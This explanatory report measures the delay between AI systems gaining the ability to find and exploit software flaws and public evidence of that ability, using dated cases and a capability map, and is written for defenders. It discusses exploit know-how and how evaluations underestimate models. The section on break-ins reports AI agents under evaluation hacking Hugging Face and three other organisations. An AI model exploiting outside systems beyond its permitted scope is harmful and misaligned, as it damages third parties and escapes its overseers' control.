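# The lag between AI systems gaining exploit-finding ability and public evidence of it, and what it means for defenders

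## What the lag is and which dates it runs between

Some mistakes in computer programs let outsiders do things the program's owner never allowed. For decades, finding these flaws took skilled people, whose tools could flag suspicious code but left them to sort real flaws from false alarms. Large language models, which are programs trained on huge quantities of text and code, can now do part of this work, and some can do all of it. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a not yet peer-reviewed survey of the published evidence, dates the first previously unknown flaws that AI agents found in real software to 2024. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview, the best-known case so far, had found thousands of serious ones.

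The lag runs from the date an AI system can first find exploitable flaws to the date of the first public evidence that it can. During that time, whoever has the system (a developer, a government agency, a criminal group or an ordinary user) may have an ability that nobody outside knows about. Defenders plan around what they think attackers can do, so a long lag leaves them relying on out-of-date estimates. Neither date is straightforward to establish.

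### One flaw, from discovery to installed patch

Suppose a company sells an invoicing program, and a mistake from 2019 lets any customer with an account read every other customer's invoices. The mistake is a vulnerability, a software flaw that an attacker could use. CERT/CC, the vulnerability-coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, defines the word more broadly, as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy. Under that definition, the mistake counts even if the company never wrote down that customers may read only their own invoices.

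An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability to do something the software's owner did not permit. Here it would be a small program that copies everyone's invoices. A researcher might write it to convince the company that the flaw is real, and a thief might write the same program to steal the invoices.

A researcher finds the flaw on 2 March and chooses coordinated disclosure, which means telling the software's maker first and publishing details only after a fix or a deadline, commonly 90 days. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* divides the process into discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness, and deployment. The researcher reports the flaw on 5 March. Within a week, the company's engineers reproduce it and give it high priority. They write and test a fix through April and May, and the company releases it with a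 public notice on 27 May. The 83 days from 5 March to 27 May are the embargo, the period in which the parties keep the details from the public.

The notice comes with a CVE record, an entry in the public international catalogue of vulnerabilities. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the organisation that assigns the flaw's number must publish the record within 72 hours of making the number public, but it can reserve the number long before that. So a CVE record shows when the flaw was published but gives little indication of when it was discovered. The year in the number may be the year the number was reserved.

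One customer, a bookkeeping firm, runs the program on its own server and installs the update on 8 September. For the 104 days before that, the flaw is an n-day on that server, meaning it is public or fixed but still open on a machine that nobody has updated. CERT/CC distinguishes a vulnerable product from a vulnerable installed copy because of cases like this, where the company repaired the product in May but the firm's copy stayed open all summer. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Anthropic's technical account of the model, that n-days are in some ways the more dangerous case, because the fix shows an attacker where to look.

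Time to exploit is the number of days from the fix or public notice to the first observed attack. If attackers first use the flaw on 30 May, the time to exploit is three days. If they found the flaw independently during the embargo, which security people call rediscovery, and used it on 20 April, the figure is minus 37 days.

In this report, a zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not know of or has not yet fixed, so the invoicing flaw is one until 27 May. Other people use the term differently, and CERT/CC's *Improving Definitions of Common Terms* lists three meanings for "zero-day vulnerability" alone. When the US government decides whether to keep a flaw secret, it counts the flaw as a zero-day only if neither the maker nor the public knows of it, so the invoicing flaw stops being one on 5 March. Carlini and colleagues use the term for a flaw that nobody had discovered.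 An AI system that writes an exploit for the invoicing flaw on 1 April has therefore exploited a zero-day under this report's definition but not under the US government's.

### The sequence of dates

An AI system's ability has its own history, separate from that of any one flaw. In the invented timeline below, a developer trains a model, tests it and announces what it can do. It then offers restricted access, where selected organisations get the model before, or instead of, the public. Later another company releases an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer seeing how they use it.

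| Date | Event | Days since the system became able |
|---|---|---|
| 10 January | Training ends. The system can find exploitable flaws, and nobody knows it. | 0 |
| 14 February | The developer's security staff test it, and it reports several flaws. | 35 |
| 21 February | Specialists confirm that the flaws are real. The holder now knows. | 42 |
| 30 March | The developer announces the ability and offers restricted access. | 79 |
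| 4 May | An outside institute tests the model and confirms the ability. | 114 |
| 8 August | Another company releases an open-weight model with the same ability. | 210 |
| 3 November | Investigators publish an account of an attack in which criminals used the open-weight model. | 297 |

The lag is 79 days if the developer's announcement counts as public evidence, 114 if outsiders must confirm it, and 297 if the evidence must be a documented attack. The developer can also say that it told the public 37 days after it knew. All four figures are correct, so a figure for "the lag" means little unless its author names both dates. The order of the rows can also change, since a documented attack might come before any announcement, or a maker might publicly credit an AI system with finding a flaw before anyone has made a general claim about that system.

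The table also mixes different holders of the ability. The criminals in the last row did not have it on 10 January. They gained it on 8 August, when they could download the model, and the first public evidence that they had it came 87 days later. An intelligence agency that had trained its own model the previous autumn would not appear in the table, and its lag would still be running. Lbath and colleagues allow for this by dating each ability separately at four levels of access: systems available only inside the organization that built them, systems for selected partners or for buyers who go through a sales contact, systems that anyone can sign up for, and open-weight models. A company's demonstration of its own unreleased model is weak evidence of what a criminal can do that day, whereas evidence about an open-weight model applies to everybody with the hardware to run it.

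### Finding, exploiting and working unattended

Finding exploitable flaws involves skills that AI systems can gain months apart. Lbath and colleagues distinguish *discovering* a vulnerability, without being pointed towards a candidate, from *validating* one, which means confirming that a suspected flaw is real and producing proof, such as a working exploit.

A model may find flaws that it can rarely exploit, so a lag for the finding ability would start on a different date from a lag for the exploiting ability. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs web-page code, but Carlini and colleagues report that it turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with the company's later model, Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits. In several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, the core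 of a widely used operating system, Mythos Preview also found flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but it did not manage to exploit any of them remotely.

The ability to exploit flaws can also develop before the ability to find them. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 Linux flaws that were already public. The model picked 40 as potentially exploitable, and more than half of its attempts to exploit those succeeded. An attacker who could only exploit known flaws would endanger machines that hadn't been updated.

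The boundary is unclear because it can be hard to tell whether a flaw is exploitable. In one case involving the FreeBSD operating system, the Anthropic team say they might have judged a flaw unusable from reading the code, and that only the attempt to exploit it showed otherwise. A system might therefore find an exploitable flaw without the system's holder realising that the flaw is exploitable.

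How much of the work a person does matters as much. Lbath and colleagues use a scale modelled on the levels of driving automation:

| Level | What the system does |
|---|---|
| A0 | Nothing in the task |
| A1 | Advises a person, who takes every action |
| A2 | Carries out the specific steps that a person sets |
| A3 | Plans and runs the whole task, though a person prepares each target or helps when it gets stuck |
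| A4 | Completes the task on a given target with no human intervention |
| A5 | Chooses its own targets and works across many of them over long periods |

Models can differ in how much human help they need to exploit the same flaw. An independent security firm showed that Opus 4.6 could exploit the FreeBSD flaw with human guidance, while Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic, both found and exploited it after a single initial request. A model that helps an expert speeds up someone who could already do the job, while one that works unattended also gives the ability to people who never had it and lets one user run many copies at once. Anthropic says that some of its engineers, who had no formal security training, asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had a complete one the next morning. For defenders, the date when models could first do this work unattended is probably more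 important than the earlier date when they could first help experts do it.

### What each kind of evidence proves

A developer's claim comes early but is the weakest evidence. It shows what the company is willing to say publicly, and outsiders often can't check it. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that some claims in their own announcement are "difficult to verify", because they withheld the details of the more than 99% of flaws that had not yet been fixed. To partly address this, they published hashes of the withheld documents. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and any change to the file produces a different one. Until Anthropic releases a document, its hash shows only that some document exists, but after the release anyone can use the hash to check that the company already had that document in April 2026.

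An independent test is stronger evidence because the tester sets the task and has no model to sell. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Mythos Preview a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to complete the whole sequence, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI concludes only that the model is "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended systems once it has access to the network. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Such a test establishes a minimum level of ability, on targets built for the test.

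When a vendor confirms a flaw in real software and credits an AI system with finding it, this removes the doubt about artificial targets and the suspicion that the model had memorised the answer, since a flaw that nobody had discovered cannot have appeared in its training data. However, a credit rarely shows how much a person helped or how many failed runs came before, and a controlled test gives more information on both. Lbath and colleagues counted 2,290 CVE records from the first ten months of 2026 that credit an AI system as finder, between 2.4% and 2.8% of all records in each quarter. They treat the count as a lower bound because most records name no tool. The count also excludes flaws that a holder keeps for its own use, because the CVE Program's rules forbid assigning numbers to vulnerabilities that nobody intends to make public.

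Forensic traces of an attack prove the most, because they show that somebody used the ability successfully against a target that had not agreed to it. The clearest example came in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was evaluating found and exploited previously unknown flaws in outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face and METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, each confirmed the attack. OpenAI could examine its own agents, but investigators get no such help from a criminal group. Lbath and colleagues found no source that attributes a measurable share of intrusions to AI agents, although reported incidents confirm that attackers have used them.

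Stronger evidence tends to appear later, so requiring it lengthens the measured lag. Lbath and colleagues, for example, find that AI systems reached unattended discovery (level A4) in June 2025 if developers' own reports count, but not until August if only results with checkable details or independent confirmation count.

### The start date

The lag starts when a system becomes able to find exploits, but nobody observes that day. Training gives no signal when it happens, so whoever holds the system learns of the ability only by testing for it. The start date falls somewhere between the last test the system failed and the first it passed.

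We can bound the lag using the dates of the last failure (F), the first success (S) and the first public evidence (P). It is at least P − S and, if the failed test can be trusted, at most P − F. In the invented timeline, the first success came on 14 February and the announcement on 30 March. If the developer had also tested a half-trained version on 20 December and found nothing, the lag would be between 44 and 100 days. The table could give it as 79 days only because the timeline is invented and includes the date the model gained the ability, which no real timeline has.

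Only the lower figure is solid. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that a developer's evaluation sets only a lower bound on what a model can do. Much depends on the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, splits up its task and checks its results. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI ability, cites an observation by Apollo Research, a group that evaluates AI models, that models which fail without tools often succeed with better support. It also cites METR's finding that, on certain tasks, how testers drew out a model's ability made more difference than which version of the model they tested. If a better scaffold would have turned the December failure into a success, the system had the ability before 20 December and the 100-day upper limit is wrong.

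Budget has the same effect. AISI found that Mythos Preview's results kept improving up to the largest amount of computation it allowed, and expects they would have improved further with more. Anthropic ran its system a thousand times on OpenBSD, a third operating system, for under $20,000 in total, and the single run that found the most serious flaw cost under $50. If a system succeeds once in a thousand runs on average, a test of ten runs will miss the ability about 99 times in 100 (0.999^10 ≈ 0.990), even though a holder willing to pay for a few thousand runs has it.

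Whether a model was already "able" before the scaffold it needed existed is a question of definition that no test settles. A sensible rule is to ask what the model's holder could have built at the time. Anthropic's scaffold for Mythos Preview was simple: an isolated computer containing the program under study, a paragraph of instructions that amounted to a request to find a vulnerability, and a different file for each copy of the model to focus on. Any holder could have built this as soon as it had the model, so the ability dates from the model. If success had depended on a technique invented a year later, the ability would date from the invention, and every holder of the old model would have gained it on learning the technique, without a new model release.

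## How long the lag has been in the documented cases

Four cases have both a date by which the developer had evidence of its system's ability and a date when the public got evidence of it. The gaps range from one day to about three months. Each gap is a minimum because it starts at the first known success, and the system may have had the ability earlier. Setting a maximum would require a dated failure by the same system.

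The table also lists two incidents in which AI agents (language models that plan and carry out tasks with software tools) broke into real systems. For these, the first date is the break-in, so the interval measures how long people took to notice and disclose it, not how long the ability had existed.

| Kind | Case | Earliest known date | First public evidence | Days between | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
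| Ability | Google's Big Sleep | Early October 2024: the team reports a flaw the agent found | 1 November 2024 | About 4 weeks | Google's own post, after the fix |
| Ability | XBOW | 26 March 2025 or earlier: the system is submitting real flaws | 24 June 2025 | 90 or more | Company post, though parts were public before |
| Ability | Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026: general internal use begins | 26 March 2026 (leak); 7 April 2026 (announcement) | 30; 42 | Draft left in an open file store, then the planned announcement |
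| Ability | GPT-6 Astra | 6 August 2026: OpenAI concludes that it cannot rule out critical ability | 7 August 2026 (that conclusion); 1 September 2026 (firm designation) | 1; 26 | Company posts |
| Incident | OpenAI agents in Hugging Face | 11 July 2026: the attack begins | 16 July 2026 (the attack); 26 August 2026 (full reports) | 5; 46 | Disclosure by the victim, then reports by OpenAI and outside investigators |
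| Incident | Anthropic models in three organisations | April 2026: the earliest break-in | 30 July 2026 | 91 to 120 | Disclosure by the developer |

### The four abilities

Project Zero, Google's vulnerability research team, built the Big Sleep agent with the company's AI laboratory, DeepMind. Google Project Zero (2024) reported that the agent had found an exploitable flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, and that SQLite's developers fixed it in early October, on the day they heard of it. IT Brew's *Google's Big Sleep AI agent finds a zero day* (2024) dates Project Zero's post to 1 November. The team also investigated why older tools had missed the flaw, which probably took some of the four weeks in between. An embargo doesn't explain the delay, since the flaw was already fixed and had never reached an official release.

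The ability may be older than October, because the SQLite experiment was the team's first extensive trial on real software. Until then, the team had measured progress on small programs with known flaws. The ability was also modest by later standards. The team gave the agent recent changes to SQLite's code and asked it to look for related mistakes, and thought a conventional testing tool tuned to SQLite would probably have done at least as well. Google's claim to a first is also narrow, because a team in a US government competition had found a less serious SQLite flaw earlier that year.

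Both the start and the end of the lag are unclear for XBOW, a company that sells automated security testing. Its system hunted for flaws on HackerOne, a platform where companies invite outsiders to report weaknesses in their products. XBOW announced in *The Road to Top 1* that the system had reached the top of HackerOne's US ranking after nearly 1,060 submissions. CyberScoop's *Is XBOW's success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting* dates the post to 24 June. XBOW gave severity ratings for the submissions of "the past 90 days alone", so the system must have been finding real flaws by 26 March.

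But some of the evidence was public before June. XBOW had already blogged about flaws its system found in open-source projects, where the system could read the code, and anyone could watch it climb the HackerOne ranking. The 90 days therefore measure only the wait for the company's full account, and nobody can say on which day the evidence became convincing. Even after the post, CyberScoop reported doubts among outsiders, some of whom thought the system was collecting low-impact flaws and would struggle with complex ones.

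Claude Mythos Preview has the best-documented timeline. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's safety report on the model, gives 24 February as the day an early version became available for internal use. Signs of unusual strength had already appeared during training. They worried Anthropic enough that, before allowing internal use, it held a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage the company's own systems, which it had never done before.

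On 26 March, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) described a draft announcement that Anthropic had left in a public file store along with thousands of other unpublished items. In the draft, the company called the model "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". A spokesperson confirmed that the company was testing a model with "meaningful advances" in cybersecurity, among other areas. Some early-access customers already had it. Anthropic published the planned announcement, with technical evidence, 12 days later.

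The leak ended the lag after 30 days if a developer's own claim counts as public evidence, but the lag lasted 42 days if the public needed examples of what the model had done. Either figure could be off by a couple of weeks, because 24 February is the date of a rollout and nobody has published the date of the first successful exploit. Carlini and colleagues described their findings on 7 April as the work of "the past month", so the firm evidence dates from around early March. The February version was also an early one, and a later version may have been the first with the full ability. Signs seen in training, however, could mean that the model had the ability before any of these dates.

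During those weeks, the public did not know that AI had reached a higher level of skill. It already knew in February that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 could find unknown flaws in working software, as Nolan recounts. In March, Anthropic's researchers wrote that Opus 4.6 was "far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them". This was accurate, but staff had been using an early Mythos Preview since February, and that model turned out to be very good at exploiting vulnerabilities. A defender who took the March statement as a guide to Anthropic's best model would have underestimated its ability to exploit them.

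OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, describes tests of GPT-6 Astra run "over the past few days" and a conclusion reached "last night" that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. The lag was one day from that conclusion, or perhaps a week from the first of those tests. OpenAI had told Axios first, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company was pausing internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

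"Cannot rule out" is a weak claim, though, and on 18 August OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still called the company's evidence preliminary. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) made the firm claim on 1 September, saying that with suitable tools and access, Astra could find previously unknown flaws and work out how to exploit them on a wide range of well-defended systems, without a human directing it step by step. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported the same day that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced features. OpenAI began releasing the model on 3 September, according to the news agency AFP. Defenders therefore waited 26 days after OpenAI's first verdict for the company to assert the ability, and about 28 days for any customer outside OpenAI to be able to try the model.

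These figures don't support ranking the companies, because each lag is measured from a different event. Big Sleep's runs from the team's report of a flaw, Mythos Preview's from when staff could use the model, and Astra's from when OpenAI reached a formal conclusion. If Astra's also ran from first internal use, it would be longer by however many days or weeks staff had the model before August.

### Break-ins by agents

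The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, four days after the disclosure, OpenAI concluded that agents it had been testing had probably carried out the attack. These dates come from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report and press coverage. Fortune (2026) also reports that OpenAI learned of the hack a week after it happened, and that the company afterwards increased its monitoring of agents and isolated its test environments more strictly. OpenAI and outside investigators published full accounts on 26 August.

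An incident shows only the latest date an ability could have begun. The agents must have been able to break in by 11 July, but they may have been able to do so for months before then. Fortune names GPT-5.6 Sol as one of the models involved, along with an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated. Astra was not involved.

Anthropic's case took longer to surface. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that the company had disclosed break-ins by its models at three real organisations, during misconfigured evaluations going back to April. The earliest came between 91 and 120 days before the disclosure on 30 July, depending on its date in April, and the later ones would have shorter lags. This lag between an incident and its disclosure should not be added to or averaged with the lag between a model gaining an ability and the public hearing of it. Anthropic announced on 7 April, early in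 the month of the first break-in, that Mythos Preview could exploit unknown flaws, but the public did not learn of the break-ins until the end of July.

The table omits two further cases because their dates are unconfirmed. In one, agents reportedly broke into the Australian Medicare portal on 18 June 2026, and the government learned of it 84 days later, on 10 September. In the other, Google's Gemini reportedly got into three companies in May, but confirmation came only in September. If those dates hold, the Hugging Face attack became public unusually quickly, probably because the victim detected it on its own and was willing to publish.

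### The capability map

Individual cases can't show when AI systems in general first reached a given level. Lbath and colleagues tried to work that out from the whole published record, in a map that runs to 7 November 2026. Each entry pairs a level of autonomy, from A0 to A5, with a grade for how often the results are correct. A level counts only if most of the results are correct. The next grade requires results to be correct as often as an expert's, or about nine times in ten where nobody has published an expert rate. The top grade requires the same accuracy on code that experts and automated testing tools had examined for years.

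For finding flaws in real software, the main dates are these:

| Level of the system's work | First system of any kind | First open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the whole task with some human help (A3); most results hold up | October 2024 | November 2025 |
| Works unattended on a given target (A4); most results hold up | June 2025 | April 2026 |
| Works unattended (A4); results as reliable as an expert's | August 2025 | October 2026 |
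| Works unattended (A4); expert reliability on heavily examined code | May 2026 | Not shown |
| Chooses its own targets (A5); most results hold up | July 2026 | Not shown |

Public evidence that AI systems could find and validate flaws unattended dates from June and August 2025, eight to ten months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Validation can include writing an exploit. Defenders who were surprised in April 2026 that an AI system could find flaws by itself had missed this evidence, though they could not have known how good the best restricted model had become.

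AI agents did most of the work of building the map. Lbath and colleagues collected 53,057 sources, including academic papers, company reports, news, incident reports and software maintainers' accounts. Two AI agents reviewed the evidence and marked 9,859 sources as relevant. A smaller language model then ranked by importance those from 2024 onwards that dealt with real software, and agents read the top 1,100 in full. For each, the agents recorded the system, its level, who could use it, the date and the success rate, and had to support each value with a quotation. A script found 99.6% of the quotations word for word in the sources, which rules out most invented evidence but does not show that a quotation supports the level assigned to it.

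Agents then scored each combination of task and access twice, once starting from these readings and once from a fresh search. The two runs agreed on whether a system had reached a level in 83% of comparisons. To test the scores, one agent argued for higher levels and another for lower ones. A third judged their proposals without knowing which side had made them, accepting 34 and rejecting 30. A further pass through 20,631 sources added 55 entries and corrected 18, usually downwards.

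Finally, two of the researchers checked the map by hand. They first scored 16 of the combinations themselves and agreed with the agents' autonomy level on only 10. They then wrote down their scoring preferences, had the agents rescore everything under those rules, and reviewed the new version entry by entry. This time they agreed on the highest level for 15 of the 16 combinations, and on the level of 107 of the 119 entries they kept. Agreement rose partly because the agents had been given the reviewers' rules, so the higher agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. Still, the two researchers agreed with each other on 88% of the entries they both rated, so the levels do not depend much on which of them did the rating. Of the 128 entries in the final map, 85 rest on direct evidence from real software, and these support the main conclusions.

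June 2025 is the least certain of the dates that matter here, because it depends entirely on XBOW's post. Lbath and colleagues credit the system with 72% genuine reports out of 886 that HackerOne's programmes had closed. XBOW's post lists 130 resolved reports, 303 accepted as real and 208 duplicates, which add up to 641, or 72%, if duplicates count as genuine. Counting them is defensible, since a flaw that someone else reported first is still a flaw. Without them, the share falls to 433, or 49%, and the system misses the requirement that most results hold up. XBOW's staff also reviewed every report before submission, which will have removed some bad ones. August 2025 is therefore the safer date. It rests on a system for testing Android apps that confirmed 97% of the unknown flaws it reported, with details that outsiders could check.

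The dates in the map are publication dates, or close to it. Each entry begins with the first source that shows both the level and the success rate for the same system, so it marks roughly when the lag ended, and the system had the ability earlier. XBOW was submitting real flaws at least three months before the post on which its June entry is based. Mythos Preview's top grade dates from May 2026, when Anthropic published results showing that independent firms had confirmed 90.6% of 1,752 findings, but staff had been using an early version since 24 February. The lag before this stronger evidence appeared was between 66 and 96 days.

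The map also isn't an independent check on the cases above, because it uses several of them. Its first unattended entry is XBOW, its entry for heavily examined code is Mythos Preview, and its first A5 entry is the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. If XBOW's account is too generous, both the table and the map contain the same error.

### Lags that have not ended

This section covers only cases where the lag has ended. If a system's holder has disclosed nothing and nobody has traced its use, the system has no date of public evidence, so it has no row in the table. The map has the same gap, because its 53,057 published sources contain nothing about abilities that nobody has made public.

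Documented lags are shorter than lags in general because a lag can be recorded only once it has ended, and the difference can be large. Suppose one new system gains the ability at the start of each month for two years. The first holder stays silent for 18 months, the second announces after one month, and the holders keep alternating in this way. The true average lag is 9.5 months. A table drawn up at the end of the two years would include all 12 quick announcements but only the 4 silent holders whose 18 months had ended, so its average would be (12 × 1 + 4 × 18) / 16 = 5.25 months. It would omit the other eight systems, which have the same ability.

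Some groups with this ability will never announce it, so waiting longer would not add them to the table. All four abilities in the table belong to companies that sell AI products or publish security research, and the companies chose when to reveal three of them. The Mythos Preview leak made the fourth public only 12 days early. A government agency or a criminal group has no planned announcement for a leak to bring forward. Sometimes an attack reveals that such a group exists. Lbath and colleagues mention a flaw in the programming language PHP that attackers were already trying to use in autumn 2026, before its embargo ended. But such an attack does not show how long the attackers had known of the flaw or whether they found it with AI.

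The missing cases also distort any trend, because the most recent lags in a table of known cases will always look short, even if companies have not become any quicker to tell the public. A system that gained the ability in August 2026 could appear in a table drawn up in early November only if its lag was about three months or less, whereas one that gained it in early 2025 could appear with a lag of a year and a half. The drop from XBOW's 90 days to Astra's single day may therefore overstate how much quicker companies have become, though some of the change may be real, since OpenAI published its Astra verdict overnight.

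## Ability that exists before anyone has tested for it

A developer cannot announce or conceal an ability it doesn't know its model has. In the invented timeline, the developer took 42 days to find out. Real cases could take much longer, because a model can gain the ability without anyone intending it, and ordinary tests can miss it.

### How a developer can miss it

Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to find or exploit flaws, according to Carlini and colleagues. They attribute the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, which also made the model better at repairing flaws. This is plausible, since a model that can follow exactly what a program does can also notice where it does something the programmer didn't intend. Without explicit training in hacking, there is also no stage of training after which someone would naturally test for the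 skill.

Developers give each new model a set of standard tasks, called a benchmark. A benchmark saturates once the best models solve nearly all of it, and then it can't distinguish a slightly better model from a far better one. The longest tasks in one AISI suite would take a person up to 12 hours. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded at them almost every time, so the suite could not show where either model would start to fail. The two models looked about equal in early comparisons, partly because many of the benchmarks were close to saturated, according to *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research organisation Epoch AI. Harder benchmarks later showed that Mythos Preview was much better at writing exploits.

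A developer can reasonably discount a high score on a benchmark built from known flaws, because the model may have read the answers during training. When Carlini and colleagues asked Mythos Preview to exploit a set of known Linux flaws, it sometimes referred to published instructions for doing so. Anthropic avoided this problem by having the model look for previously unknown flaws, but a developer has to choose to do this and pay specialists to check the results.

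Testers also cap how long a model may work, usually by limiting tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. On AISI's suite of short hacking tasks, models solved about 8% only after processing at least 10 million tokens, and some took up to 50 million. A tester who stopped every run at 5 million would have recorded the models as unable to solve those tasks.

Testing a model with only one scaffold, whether simple or elaborate, can also underestimate its ability. The security company Forescout asked Claude Opus 4.6 to look for serious flaws in OpenNDS, a program that runs the login pages of public Wi-Fi networks. With a plain request, the model found a previously unknown flaw in one run out of five, which Forescout's own researchers had missed when they examined the program by hand. With a specialised scaffold, Claude agents found two other unknown flaws but missed this one,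 because the scaffold took its leads from conventional scanners that couldn't follow data between the program's two languages.

In the same tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-codex refused to write exploits, and Forescout scored the refusals as failures. That is fair for a study of what inexperienced attackers can get from a model, but it doesn't show what the model could do for its developer, who can switch the safeguards off.

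Even with good tests, an ability can go unnoticed if nobody thinks to look for it. Mythos Preview found thousands of flaws that earlier models had not, but Chauvin argues in *Vulnerabilities and exploits* that this is largely because those models "had not been given the chance". He thinks nobody had ever searched most of that code for flaws. Carlini and colleagues make a similar point about a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, which was in the sort of code that people skip because they assume someone has already checked it.

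### Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview

In March, Anthropic said that Opus 4.6 was much weaker at exploiting flaws than at finding them. Its internal tests supported this, since the model almost never succeeded when it tried to write exploits on its own. The tests the company published in April show how much difference one new model made.

In the Firefox experiment, Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and gained partial control in 29 more attempts. Both models started from the same flaws, which Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147 and Firefox 148 had already fixed, so the difference is in exploiting flaws, not finding them. The team ran the exploits against a test program that imitated one part of Firefox but lacked the browser's defences, including the barrier that normally confines a web page's code. The result therefore does not mean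 that Mythos Preview could have taken over a user's computer 181 times. Several of the successful attempts may also have used the same flaw.

A broader test covered roughly a thousand open-source projects. Each model got one run at each of about 7,000 entry points, the places where outside data enters a program. The team graded the worst crash the model could cause on five tiers, from a basic crash to complete control over what the program does next.

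| Worst result | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 and 2 | About 250 to 275 | 595 |
| Tiers 3 and 4 | 1 | A handful |
| Tier 5 (complete control) | 0 | 10 |

Mythos Preview caused a little over twice as many low-tier crashes as Opus 4.6. It also reached tier 5 on ten fully up-to-date programs, while Opus 4.6 reached it on none. A team that counted only crashes would have seen steady progress and missed the more important change at tier 5. A team that ran a smaller test might have missed it too. At a rate of ten successes in 7,000 entry points, a sample of 100 would have contained no tier 5 result about 87% of the time.

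The computation was cheap. Besides the OpenBSD search, the team spent roughly $10,000 on several hundred runs over FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing program, and found several important flaws. Mythos Preview needed half a day and under $1,000 to turn a known Linux flaw into an exploit that gives an ordinary user full control of the machine. A harder exploit took less than a day and under $2,000. These figures exclude the cost of staff, who spent several days checking and writing up the two Linux exploits alone.

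All of these results come from the company that sells the model, but Epoch AI's review supports the main one. It combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

Epoch AI also distinguishes an early version of Mythos Preview, which was very close to GPT-5.5 in these skills, from the much stronger version that partners received in April. This makes it more likely that the full ability appeared only after staff began using the model in February, and that the lag was shorter than 42 days. It also shows that test results from an early version of a model may not hold for the finished one.

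### Whether cheaper models could already do it

Some critics thought that public models could already find the flaws Anthropic had publicized. If they were right, the ability had been publicly available for months before April, and the lag was much longer than Anthropic's dates suggest.

The best-known test came from AISLE, a company that runs its own AI system for finding and repairing flaws. Fort reports in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that AISLE gave eight small or cheap models the FreeBSD function containing the most prominent flaw Mythos Preview had found. All eight spotted it, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens. On a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, one model gave the full explanation and another described the code as robust.

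But AISLE had told the models where to look. For the FreeBSD flaw, it also told them that the code handled network data and which value an outsider could set. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that such help makes the comparison unfair. Fort himself says the experiments do not show that open models could find and exploit the FreeBSD flaw from start to finish.

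Two other groups measured how much it matters to point a model to the right code. In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), the code-scanning company Semgrep ran five public models eight times each on the same two flaws, first with the whole file and then with only the relevant function. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, David and Gervais (2026) gave three models the right file and tools for searching it, with three attempts at each of six flaws. GPT-5.5 found the intended flaw in 5 of its 18 attempts, a Claude Opus model in 1 and the open-weight Kimi K2 in none. The models often settled early on other suspicious-looking code in the same file.

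| What the models received | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|
| The relevant code only, eight small or cheap models | All eight found it | One explained it fully |
| The relevant function only, five public models | Four found it in at least 7 of 8 runs | Four explained part of it, rarely all |
| The whole file and search tools, three models | 4 of 9 attempts | 0 of 9 attempts |
| The whole file, five public models | Main finding in 2 of 40 runs | Main finding in 1 of 40 runs |

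Narrowing the search clearly contributes most to finding a flaw, and in a replication the person who narrows it already knows where the flaw is. An AI system looking for new flaws has to search without that knowledge.

False alarms add to the difficulty. After a reader's challenge, AISLE gave six models the repaired FreeBSD function three times each, and the models still reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs. Repaired code looks a lot like flawed code, so ordinary code may cause fewer mistakes. But if a program had 10,000 functions, one of them flawed, and a model wrongly flagged one in ten of the rest, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms for one real flaw. A good scaffold can filter out false alarms. Forescout's produced 72 alerts for OpenNDS and discarded 66 of them. Another agent then tested the remaining six on a running copy and rejected four, which left two real flaws.

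The failures on whole files are weak evidence too. If a model succeeded in 30% of runs, eight straight failures would still happen about 6% of the time. David and Gervais allowed 15 minutes and 250,000 tokens of input per stage, whereas Anthropic needed a thousand runs to find its flaw in OpenBSD. David and Gervais present their result as a test of one set-up and don't claim that the models would fail in any other.

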